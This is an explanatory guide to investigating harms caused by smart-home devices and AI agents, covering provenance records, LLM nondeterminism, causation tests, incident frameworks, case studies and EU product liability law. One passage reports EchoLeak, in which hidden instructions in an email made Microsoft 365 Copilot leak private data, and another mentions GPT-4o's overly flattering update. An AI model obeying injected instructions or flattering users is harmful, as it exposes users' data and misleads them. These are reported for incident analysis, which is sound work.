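A list of matched events doesn't show how they are connected. Pasquier, Eyers and Bacon (2019), in *Personal Data and the Internet of Things*, point out that ordinary logs often fail to capture causal relationships in systems spread over many machines. Provenance, the record of where data came from and which decisions and actions it led to, can show these relationships as a graph. Its points represent pieces of data, processes that use or produce data, and whoever is responsible for them. (The W3C's standard for these graphs, PROV, calls the responsible parties "agents", a term unrelated to AI agents.) Its arrows run from each item to whatever it depended on, so the graph never loops and a reader can follow it back in time.

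The natural place to start is the actuator, because the physical change is usually what nobody disputes. In the heating case, a complete graph would read as follows:

1. The valve's position, "closed", came from a run of its motor.
2. The motor ran on a command from the hub.
3. The hub was relaying a command from the vendor's cloud.
4. The agent issued that command after classifying the flat as empty.
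5. The classification used three values, one each for the phone, the door and motion.
6. The phone and door values lead back to messages from real devices. "No motion" leads back only to the rule about silent sensors.

The last step is the most useful, because a plain list of inputs would show "no motion" but not where it came from. The graph can show the source only if its designers made the software record the missing message.

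The rule about silent sensors also dates from long before the January night. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, wanted records to cover choices like this. They define decision provenance as the use of provenance methods to expose "decision pipelines", meaning a decision's inputs, its nature and everything that follows from it. This applies both while a system is being designed and while it is running. The records would show which company supplied or received each piece of data, how it processed the data, how it had configured its system and, where relevant, what its staff did. An investigator could also follow the pipeline forwards, for example to find other flats where the same rule closed a valve.

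Singh and colleagues expected such records to help identify the system that caused a harm, and suggested that companies could demand them from each other by contract. But they were proposing a direction for research and had no finished system. Even a vendor that keeps excellent records of its own pipeline can't supply the model company's part of the record.

### What ProvThings managed

Wang and colleagues built a working system of this kind, called ProvThings, for Samsung's SmartThings platform. To their knowledge, it was the first to trace causes through long chains of separate home apps and devices. SmartThings ran its apps in Samsung's cloud, along with a program that represented each physical device. ProvThings added recording code to both kinds of program before they ran, so the devices and the platform needed no changes. A central recorder merged the records into one graph.

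Recording every instruction would have produced far too much data, so ProvThings kept only what could affect security: sensitive data (such as the state of a lock), sensitive operations (such as the command to open it), and the steps connecting them.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a customer comes home to an open door and missing belongings, with no sign of forced entry. A search of the lock's activity that day returns a single unlock command, at 15:32 on 1 May. An investigator traces the command to an app that was supposed to lock the door when everyone left. On 1 April the app had fetched the word "unlock" from an attacker's website, and it then waited until a set date had passed and the house was empty. Someone who read only the log for 1 May would have found the command but not its source.

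For the main test, the team built apps that carried out 26 attacks, 12 based on reported weaknesses in connected devices and 14 adapted from smartphone malware. Two of the researchers worked out by hand what each graph should contain. ProvThings reproduced every point and connection in these graphs, which had between 6 and 173 points. The result is strong, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers had written the attack apps themselves and had all the source code. They also assumed that the devices and Samsung's cloud had not been compromised, so a hacked sensor could have sent false messages and produced a false graph.

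| Measurement | Selective recording | Recording everything |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay, average of 236 simulated apps | 20.6% | 40.4% |
| Extra delay, physical siren | 5.3% | 13.8% |
| Extra delay, text message about power use | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| Data from 168,000 events | 89 MB | 219 MB |

The 5% overhead reported in the paper's abstract comes from the two tests with physical devices. The average for the simulated apps was four times as high, but still only about 75 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues estimated that a very active home, with 500 events a day, would need 260 KB of storage. By contrast, Pasquier and colleagues cite measurements of more detailed provenance on ordinary computers, where each machine could generate several thousand graph elements a second. Selective recording makes the idea practical in a home, but it requires deciding in advance what will matter.

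ProvThings could not run in the same form today. In late 2022 Samsung began shutting down the system that ran these apps in its cloud. Much of the device software moved onto the hub, and outside developers now host many apps on their own servers. A successor would need a recorder in each of these places and permission from each owner. It would also have to handle AI models. ProvThings followed variables through code, but a language model computes its answer through billions of multiplications and additions, with no readable series of instructions linking the answer to the input. A graph can record the input and output, with the model as a single step between them.

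### Why re-running the model may give a different answer

An investigator who reaches that step may want to give the model the same question again. If the hub vendor put the two-out-of-three rule in its code, running the code on the same inputs will classify the flat as empty every time, but if the vendor wrote the rule into the system prompt and left the model to apply it, a second run may give a different result.

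One reason is that the model company may have updated or withdrawn the model since January. Another is that the model's input may have changed. The input can include the time, earlier messages and instructions from more than one company, and leaving out any of these can change the answer.

Language models also normally involve chance, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and choose each at random from the likely candidates. Developers can turn this off by setting a value called temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding). Many people assume this makes the output repeatable.

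Running a language model again on the same input often doesn't give the same output, because computers round numbers as they go and the order of the arithmetic affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 on a computer, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The differences in a language model are much smaller, but they can change which token it picks when two are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence that the same model completes with "eggs" on one run and "butter" on another.

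Horace He and colleagues measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, *Connectionism*, September 2025). They ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. Their explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, is that a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order of the arithmetic. When they used code that did the arithmetic the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. In the heating case, then, the answer could in principle have depended on how many other people were using the model at 22:14, and the model company probably has no record of that.

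Different equipment can have the same effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that greedy decoding did not guarantee the same output across them. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 reduced the differences considerably. *Stochastic CHAOS* also lists driver and software updates as causes, and cites experiments in which accuracy on the same set of tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a fix that needs no retraining and adds less than 4% to response time with small batches, but does not guarantee identical outputs.

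Small differences are less likely to change a one-word answer such as "empty" than a long one, because there are only one or two points where they could alter the output. If the model writes out its reasoning first, there are hundreds.

The vendor therefore needs to have saved the input and output when the model ran, along with the model version and settings. The input should be the complete text the model received, including every system prompt. An expert can then replay the saved input to find out how typical the answer was. If 990 of 1,000 runs on the same version return "empty", the January answer was typical of the model, and if only 12 do, it was rare. A replay can't replace the saved output as evidence of what the model answered that night. Asking the model to explain itself afterwards can't either, because its explanation would be new text from a new run.

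### The water meter in *State v. Bates*

Saved data can mislead even when it is precise. On the morning of 22 November 2015, James Bates called 911 from his home in Bentonville, Arkansas, and reported finding his friend Victor Collins dead in the hot tub. He told police he had gone to bed at 1 a.m. The city's smart meter recorded the home's water use every hour. According to the police affidavit quoted in *Smart Water Meter Data Considered Evidence In Murder Case* (Jerome, 2017), the house used 50 gallons between 1 and 2 a.m. and 90 gallons in the following hour. Earlier that evening, with all the guests there, it had never used more than 10 gallons in an hour. Police thought the extra water was consistent with someone hosing down the patio. They arrested Bates in February 2016, and he faced a charge of first-degree murder.

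Bates suggested to the campaign group Stop Smart Meters! that the meter's clock might have confused a.m. and p.m. He said he had used about the same amount of water to fill the hot tub earlier that day, but the meter data showed no large use at that time. But in CNN's *Did Alexa listen to this Arkansas man's murder?*, his lawyer, Kimberly Weber, argued that the home had used nearly as much water 12 hours earlier. If the meter recorded both peaks, a wrong clock can't explain the one at night. If it recorded only one, Weber must have had another source for the earlier use.

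The clock theory could be tested against the home's past data, which police had reviewed back to October 2013. The clock would have had to be 12 hours fast to record an afternoon's water use in the early hours of the next day. Unless the fault was recent, the data should have shown little water use in the afternoon and morning showers recorded in the evening.

Even if its clock had been accurate, the meter could not have shown who used the water, what for, or when within the hour. The exact time matters when a man claims to have gone to bed at the start of that hour. Police also relied on phone records, but the calls listed in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's report of the arrest were just before 1 a.m., around 4 a.m. and later in the morning, all outside the two hours of heavy water use.

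A judge dismissed the charges on 29 November 2017 at the prosecutor's request. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Charges dropped in hot tub death* reports that the prosecutor had concluded that the evidence "could support more than one reasonable explanation". Another of Bates's lawyers, Kathleen Zellner, credited the medical evidence, not any flaw in the meter. The criminal case never went to trial, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Federal lawsuit dismissed in Bates case*, so no trial court ruled on the clock. A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable, but it would not have shown whether the clock was right when the meter recorded the time. In England, where courts presume that computers work properly, Bates would have needed evidence to cast doubt on the meter.

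### Mark the gaps and grade the rest

A timeline that presents every entry with equal confidence can lead to the same mistake as the meter data did. Four grades of confidence are probably enough. An entry is *confirmed* if independent records agree on it, *recorded* if it comes from one source and nothing contradicts it, *inferred* if no record shows it but other entries imply it, and *disputed* if the records conflict. Records are independent only if different parties made them from their own observations. The hub log and the cloud log both belong to the hub vendor, and one may repeat what the other sent, so their agreement doesn't confirm an entry.

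A gap in the records needs its own line in the timeline, with a start, an end and a reason. The component may never have recorded that period, someone may have deleted the record, or a company may not have handed it over yet. The investigator can still try to obtain a record that a company holds, and a deletion may have legal consequences. Investigators should not fill a gap with what probably happened, because later readers will mistake the guess for a record.

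The timeline for the cold flat might look like this before the model company and the valve maker reply. Times follow the cloud's clock.

| Time | Event | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 22:13:50 | Motion sensor sends its last reading | Implied by the hub's later entry | Inferred |
| 22:13:50 | Hub marks the sensor as silent | Hub log, corrected by 40 seconds | Recorded |
| Before 22:14:05 | Agent receives its inputs and classifies the flat as empty | Vendor has not produced the inputs or the output | Gap |
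| 22:14:05 | Cloud sends the command to close the valve | Cloud log | Recorded |
| Within seconds | Valve closes | Hub log, until the valve's own memory confirms it | Recorded |
| Overnight | Rooms cool | Closed valve, −6 °C outside | Inferred |
| 08:00 | Flat is at 9 °C | Ambulance crew's note and a neighbour's thermometer | Confirmed |

A conclusion is only as reliable as the weakest entry it depends on. Two recorded entries and a clock correction with a wide margin support the conclusion that the vendor's system sent the command after marking the sensor as silent. To conclude that the agent closed the valve because of the silence, the investigator also needs the missing record of what the agent received, which the vendor has yet to produce.

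## Decide what caused the harm

A finished timeline gives the order of events, but an event can come before a harm without causing it. The investigator now has to work out which entries made a difference. Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, which a factor passes only if the harm would not have happened without it.

The test gives sensible answers for much of the cold flat case, but not for the three signals. If the vendor's cloud had not sent the command at 22:14, the valve would have stayed open and the flat would have stayed warm. With a safe minimum temperature, the valve would have reopened during the night. Both answers assume that the cold, rather than a fall or an illness, caused the tenant's hypothermia, which a doctor would have to determine.

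### Three wrong signals and no but-for cause

The phone, the door sensor and the motion sensor all wrongly indicated that the tenant was out, and the agent needed only two such signals. Correcting any one would still have left two wrong, so whoever answers for that signal can truthfully say that fixing it alone would have changed nothing. By the but-for test, none of the signals caused the harm, although together they led the agent to classify the flat as empty.

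Courts faced this problem long before smart homes existed. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with another fire before it reached the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could not escape liability just because the other fire might have done the same damage. The legal scholar Richard Wright later developed a test, known as NESS, under which a factor counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The motion signal passes because it and the phone signal were together enough to make the agent close the valve, and the phone signal alone was not. The other two signals pass by the same reasoning.

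### Actual cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave a more general account in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). They describe a case as a set of variables, with equations for how each one depends on the others. The model for the flat is small:

- The agent classifies the flat as empty if at least two of the three signals suggest that it is.
- The cloud sends the command to close the valve if the agent classifies the flat as empty.
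- The tenant comes to harm if the command arrives and the valve has no minimum temperature.

In plain terms, a factor is an actual cause if both it and the harm occurred, and the harm would have depended on it under some change to the other facts. That change must not prevent the harm by itself. Halpern and Pearl also require a cause to have no superfluous parts, so the dead sensor combined with the colour of the hub does not count as a cause.

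To test the motion signal, suppose that the phone had correctly shown the tenant at home. The motion and door signals would still both indicate "empty", so the agent would still close the valve. Correcting the motion signal as well would leave only one signal for "empty", and the valve would stay open, so the motion signal is an actual cause. Correcting both the phone and door signals would not be a fair test, because the harm would then be avoided whatever the motion sensor did.

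Halpern revised the definition in 2015 to restrict which hypothetical changes count. Under the newer version, any pair of wrong signals is a cause, and each signal is only part of a cause. For an investigator, the difference is mostly in wording, since the owner of a wrong signal remains part of the case under both versions.

The account also handles a defence the vendor might try, that the flat would have gone cold anyway. Suppose the building's boiler failed at 02:00. The radiators would have been cold by morning even without the command, so the command might fail the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar case, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock to arrive breaks it. The second rock would have broken the bottle if it had still been there, but only the first throw is a cause. If the tenant was already hypothermic at 01:30, the valve is the cause and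 the boiler is not. If the hypothermia set in towards dawn, both may have contributed. Because the answer depends on these times, a clock error of an hour could change who is responsible.

Halpern and Pearl accept that the result depends on the model, and two competent experts can build different models. For example, whether the rule that a silent sensor means no motion counts as a cause depends on which alternative design it is compared with. If the vendor had programmed its software to ignore silent sensors, the phone and the door would still have produced two votes for "empty", and the valve would have closed. If the vendor had programmed it to keep the heating on whenever a sensor was silent, the flat would have stayed warm. The rule is therefore a but-for cause when compared with the second design but not the first. The tenant's expert has to name the alternative and show that a careful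 vendor would have chosen it. Keeping the heating on is the stronger candidate, because heating an empty flat by mistake wastes some gas, while turning off the heating in an occupied one can injure someone.

### The degree of responsibility

Calling seven things "a cause" does not help much in deciding which to look at first. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a score for each cause:

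degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor decisive. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to change sides before any single vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

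| Factor in the cold flat | Other changes needed (k) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sensor's silence, counted as no motion | 1 | 1/2 |
| Phone wrongly shows the tenant away | 1 | 1/2 |
| Door sensor wrongly suggests that the tenant left | 1 | 1/2 |
| Command to close the valve | 0 | 1 |
| Valve has no minimum temperature | 0 | 1 |
| −6 °C outside | 0 | 1 |
| Tenant at home | 0 | 1 |

The table is useful for deciding what to fix. A minimum temperature set in the valve would have protected the tenant that night, whatever went wrong earlier in the system, while replacing the motion sensor would not have.

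The scores can't be read as shares of blame or used to divide the damages. They add up to 5.5, and rescaling them to 100% would give the weather and the tenant more than a third of the total. The formula also leaves out who had a duty to act, what they knew, and how cheaply they could have prevented the harm.

A company could also lower its scores by building a worse system. If the agent used ten signals, all of them wrong, and still needed only two to close the valve, k would be 8 and each signal would score 1/9, even though the flat would be just as cold.

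Chockler and Halpern keep blame separate from responsibility for this reason. They define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which one of them has the only live bullet. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The valve maker's blame similarly depends on whether it knew that hubs would leave its valves closed in winter with nobody watching. Investigators would have to look for that in its files, because an analysis of the night's events can't show what it knew. A jury would set the legal share of fault on wider grounds than the degree of blame.

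### System, context and the agent's own errors

The command to close the valve scores 1, but "the agent sent the command" doesn't explain why the agent sent it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to investigate why an agent acted as it did. It borrows from aviation, where accident investigators use a system called HFACS to trace a crash from a pilot's unsafe act back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation.

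Ezell and colleagues' framework has three groups of factors. System factors come from development and stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt and scaffolding, which is the code that prepares the model's inputs and carries out its outputs. Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or bad information. Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's observation, understanding, decision-making or action. The term refers to visible flaws in the agent's output and does not assume that the agent thinks as a person does. These flaws are the most direct causes of the harm, but they usually result from system or contextual factors.

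Applied to the flat, the framework produces a list of hypotheses.

| Group | Hypothesis | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| System: prompt or scaffolding | The rules count silence as no motion and need only two signals | Hub vendor |
| System: training | The model gives a confident answer on thin evidence | Model company |
| Context: information | A dead sensor, a wrong phone location and a wrong door reading | Sensor maker, hub vendor, landlord |
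| Context: tools | The valve has no minimum temperature, and the agent may have no reading of how cold the rooms are | Valve maker, hub vendor |
| Context: task | The agent's instructions mention saving energy but not frost | Hub vendor |
| Cognitive: understanding | The agent concludes from missing data that nobody is at home | Model company, hub vendor |
| Cognitive: decision-making | It closes the valve fully without considering a lower setting or a message to the tenant | Hub vendor, model company |
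| Cognitive: action | It never checks the result | Hub vendor |

Some of these explanations exclude each other. If the vendor's code turned missing sensor data into "no motion" before it reached the model, the model did not misread its input. The input was false, and the model had no way to tell. If the model received "no data since 22:03" and concluded that the tenant was out, the model made the error, though the vendor still chose to rely on it. Only the agent's input can show which happened, and the vendor has not yet produced it.

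Ezell and colleagues run into the same difficulty with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make this office assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues can tell from public information that the scaffolding failed to filter the email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. They want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of tools, partly so that investigators can settle such questions. Any reasoning the agent wrote out may also help, but they warn that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

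The framework also covers factors that cause harm only in combination. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. The flat could be a similar case, since even the two-out-of-three vote is a reasonable way to cope with one bad sensor.

Ezell and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and it has a noticeable gap for ambient systems. It focuses on what went into the agent's action and covers less of what happens afterwards, when a valve, a bed or a police force responds.

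### A bed that depended on the cloud

The Pod, made by the US company Eight Sleep, is a mattress cover that heats and cools the sleeper. Some versions come with a base that raises the head or legs. Software called Autopilot adjusts the temperature during the night. In October 2025, the owner's controls also ran through cloud servers rented from Amazon Web Services.

Early on 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's automated management of internet addresses made an important database service in Northern Virginia unreachable. Thousands of websites and apps stopped working. Some owners of Eight Sleep's Pod couldn't change the temperature or position of their beds, and a few reported that their beds stayed too hot or got stuck upright. The company's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised and promised to make the product outage-proof. Within days the company released a backup mode that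 lets owners control the bed from their phones over Bluetooth when the cloud is unavailable.

Most press coverage attributed the beds' failure to Amazon's outage. The but-for test supports that, since the beds would have worked without the outage. It supports a second cause, the missing local control, just as strongly, and both score 1. Eight Sleep could do nothing about the outage, but it could decide how a bed should behave during one. The company produced a fix so quickly that it could probably have done so before the outage.

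No agent made a wrong decision here, so an investigator would find no bad command. The harm came from commands that never arrived, which leave no entry in a device's log. In the flat, by contrast, a wrong command did arrive, but both devices kept their last setting regardless of the effect on the person beside them. A valve that reopened at, say, 16 °C would have protected the tenant from both a bad classification and a cloud outage. The lack of a minimum temperature is therefore the most important design question in the heating case.

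### The alert at Kenwood High School

That evening, four pupils were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a lift home after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was eating Doritos. The following account comes from the pupils' lawsuit, as reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They made the boys kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer said, "It's the Omnilert."

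Omnilert is a Virginia company whose software searches images from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County's schools began using it in 2023. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that the state's Inspector General for Education put the number of cameras at 9,500. Staff at Omnilert's monitoring service look at the image of a possible gun before the school hears of it, and in this case they passed it on.

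The official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:04 | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 19:05–19:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 19:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
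| 19:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Fifteen people received the notification, five in the school system and ten in the police department, according to the Inspector General. Three people, one of whom worked with the police, reviewed the alert and cancelled it at 19:06, 17 minutes before officers arrived. The department therefore had the correct information, but it still sent armed officers because the principal's report came by telephone, outside the system that held the cancellation. As the report was passed on, the cancelled computer alert came to be described as a suspicious person with a weapon.

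The Inspector General's findings, published in November 2025, help explain why the principal reported it. The alert came as a text message with a link to a video, which the principal opened and paused to enlarge the image. The report found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who said the grounds were clear. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents pupils in the lawsuit, is more critical, saying on its *Omnilert* page that the principal sent the officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active.

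School officials told the investigators that administrators had received training in person before the system went live, but the Inspector General could not confirm this because the district produced no attendance logs. Such logs might have settled whether the principal had been taught that only the central safety office decides whether to call the police. Ignoring the rule was largely a personal failure if the principal had learned it, but the district is more at fault if nobody had taught it.

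#### What set off the alert

Early news reports said that the software had mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun. A company spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image had made it look like one. Allen disagreed when the police showed him the picture. The Inspector General concluded that the bag alone was not the trigger. The report, as quoted in The Banner, attributed the perceived threat to "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle". *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the same finding slightly differently, as a combination of hand movements, the object's position and its reflective properties.

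These accounts differ less than they seem to. If reflections mattered, the bag contributed, because skin does not shine like foil. An expert with the original frames and the same software version could run a but-for test by editing out the bag and checking whether the software still raises the alert, then restoring the bag and changing the hand. The results would be better evidence than anyone's description of the picture.

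According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that there was a gun, and more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false. Matthews reports narrower figures from the Inspector General. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that its software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools over two years required a call to the police. Not all the other alerts were mistakes, because some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look. Still, if the 90% figure is right, nobody should have taken it as the chance that a pupil was armed, because past alerts showed that the chance was far lower.

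#### The disagreement about bias

Before the investigation, the Inspector General had received complaints that the software singled out disadvantaged pupils and pupils of colour. The report found that Omnilert "did not show any bias" because the software considers only moving objects and takes no account of race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, said afterwards that he still believed racial bias had played a part. He was sceptical of the technology's use on Black people, especially those with dark skin, and doubted that the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. Civil rights groups quoted by AFRO also called the incident systemic bias and a failure of leadership.

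The Inspector General's reason is only a partial answer. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with dark skin, for example if few of its training images showed it or if a dark hand and a dark object are hard to tell apart in poor light. Finding out whether this software does so requires comparing false alerts across groups of pupils. Davis's point about the principal also remains open, because it concerns a human decision and facts about the software can't answer it.

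#### Several necessary causes

Kenwood is difficult because so many factors pass the but-for test, whereas the heating case had causes that failed it. The police would not have come if any one of the software's alert, the decision by Omnilert's staff to forward it, the principal's report or the officer's call to the precinct had not happened, so each scores 1. A check by the precinct would probably have stopped the response as well. A better-designed message might have, although nobody can be sure that the principal would have noticed it. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Banner that really bad events have "multiple failure points", which fits the evidence better than any single explanation.

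The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* entry shows the problem with having to pick a single cause. It draws on three early news reports, and an automatic classifier has listed "AI" as the main cause and a lack of capability or robustness as the type of risk. One of those reports wrongly describes the AI as calling the police. Ezell and colleagues had criticised public databases for relying on news articles, which rarely contain the information needed to identify causes. The entry omits the cancellation, which is the most useful fact for anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

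At the other extreme, Omnilert has publicised a radio interview in which the Inspector General, Richard Henry, said, "We found that this system works 100% of the time." That may be true if "works" means that the software sends an alert whenever an image meets its criteria. But Henry's statement doesn't establish whether the criteria were right, or whether the company's messages were safe to act on.

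The lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, names the company, the county, the school board and individual officials. The pupils want damages and a court order to stop the county from using such systems until it has proper procedures for verifying alerts and passing on cancellations. Their lawyers recommend that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. Either measure would have worked at Kenwood even if the software and the principal had made the same mistakes.

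### Blaming the nearest person

After the incident, school officials and Omnilert both said the company's system had worked as intended, and the district retrained its administrators. If the system worked and the remedy is to train people, the natural conclusion is that a person was at fault, most obviously the principal.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can end up taking the blame for harm, which protects the technology and its makers. The operator was the last person to touch the system but often had little control over what happened. Elish named this pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

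One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the plant sent the command to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Early accounts blamed operator error. An investigator would make the same mistake as the operators by treating "valve closed" in a hub's log as proof of the valve's real position.

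A good reply to Elish is that people near a machine do sometimes cause the harm. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded that the operators' actions were the main factor in turning a minor incident into a serious accident. In *Benavides*, George McGee was reaching for his phone when his Tesla ran the stop sign. An investigator who treats every accusation against a person as scapegoating will miss such causes, and may excuse someone who ignored a clear warning. The Lawyers' Committee similarly says of Kenwood that no AI system relieves officials of the duty to use their own judgement.

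Elish's argument is compatible with this. The same commission attributed the operators' actions to their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. Accident investigators use the substitution test to separate individual error from causes like these. They ask whether another person with the same training, looking at the same screen, would probably have done the same. If so, replacing or retraining the individual will not prevent the next accident.

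The test gives a mixed result for the principal. Many people would have missed a cancellation while enlarging a picture of what looked like a gun, and the principal says they tried to reach the safety office. But the alert was 13 minutes old when they reported it, and the district's procedure left the decision to call the police to its safety staff. A fair finding would probably name the principal's report as a cause of the harm, and the message design and unproven training as reasons for that report.

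An ambient system may have no operator, so blame can fall on the person who was hurt. The hub vendor might point out that the tenant's phone gave the wrong location, perhaps because the battery had died or the tenant had switched off location sharing. On the model above, that signal scores 1/2, the same as the dead sensor. But the tenant had not agreed to be part of the heating control and had no warning that an uncharged phone could close a valve. Almost any 81-year-old in the same flat might have let the phone run down, so the substitution test points to the people who made the heating depend on it.

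## Bring or defend a claim under European product liability law

Seven factors contributed to the harm in the cold flat, but under European product liability law a company pays only if one of its products was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The tenant does not have to prove that anyone was careless, and a company that took every reasonable precaution can still be liable.

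The rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. Directives take effect through national laws, so the tenant would sue under the law of their own country. No country may make its rules stricter or more lenient than the Directive, except where the Directive allows this. The articles contain the rules, and judges use the numbered recitals before the articles to help interpret them.

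### Check which rules apply

The Directive covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. The date that matters is when the maker or importer first supplied the individual item, so a valve that reached a wholesaler in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive even if a landlord buys it in 2027. The 1985 directive has no rules on disclosing evidence and none of the new presumptions, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Much of the equipment now in European homes will remain under it for years.

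A software update can bring an older product under the new rules if it modifies the product substantially, for example by giving it a purpose that the maker's risk assessment did not foresee and creating a new hazard. Continuous learning by an AI system can have the same effect. Replacing a fixed heating timetable with an agent that guesses whether anyone is at home would probably count as a substantial modification, but correcting a display error would not. For simplicity, suppose that all the equipment in the heating case reached the market in 2027 and the cold night was in January 2028.

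EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt laws implementing the directive, and many are likely to miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports their progress as of late summer.

| Stage in late summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
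| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group, after its parliament passed the law on 8 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the law as the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. On 4 December, Austria had a ministry draft but still no government bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky. Sweden will be at least three weeks late, because a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

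A tenant in a country that is late in putting the Directive into national law can't normally rely on the Directive itself against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and someone who loses out because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

### Products, components and related services

The Directive defines a product as any movable item, even one built into a building, and expressly includes software. This covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, so the valve and the agent in the hub vendor's data centre are both products. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

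The Directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover e-books or bare source code. It also does not cover open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. The volunteers behind a free home-automation program would therefore not be liable for it, but a company that built the program into a hub it sold would be. Software supplied free of charge can still be commercial, for example if users provide personal data in exchange and the supplier uses it for advertising.

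A component is anything built into a product or connected with it, including a "related service", a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions. The heating agent does something very similar to one of the recitals' examples, a service that monitors and regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. Internet access is not a related service, because the product's maker doesn't control it. But a product that becomes unsafe when the connection drops can itself be defective, so the maker of a bed that injured someone during a cloud outage could not simply blame the outage.

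A manufacturer is liable for faults in another company's component only if the component is within its control, meaning that the manufacturer added it or agreed to its addition. The hub vendor chose the rented model and built it into its service, so it is liable for the model's faults as well as its own. A manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. So if the valve simply works with any hub that uses a common radio standard, its maker is liable only for the valve, not for the vendor's agent.

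### Whom the tenant can sue

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which includes any company that puts its own name on a product someone else made. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. If a component within the manufacturer's control made the product defective, the tenant can also sue the component's maker. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are liable too. If it has neither in the EU, the tenant can sue a fulfilment service provider, a company that handles at least two of storage, packing, addressing and dispatch.

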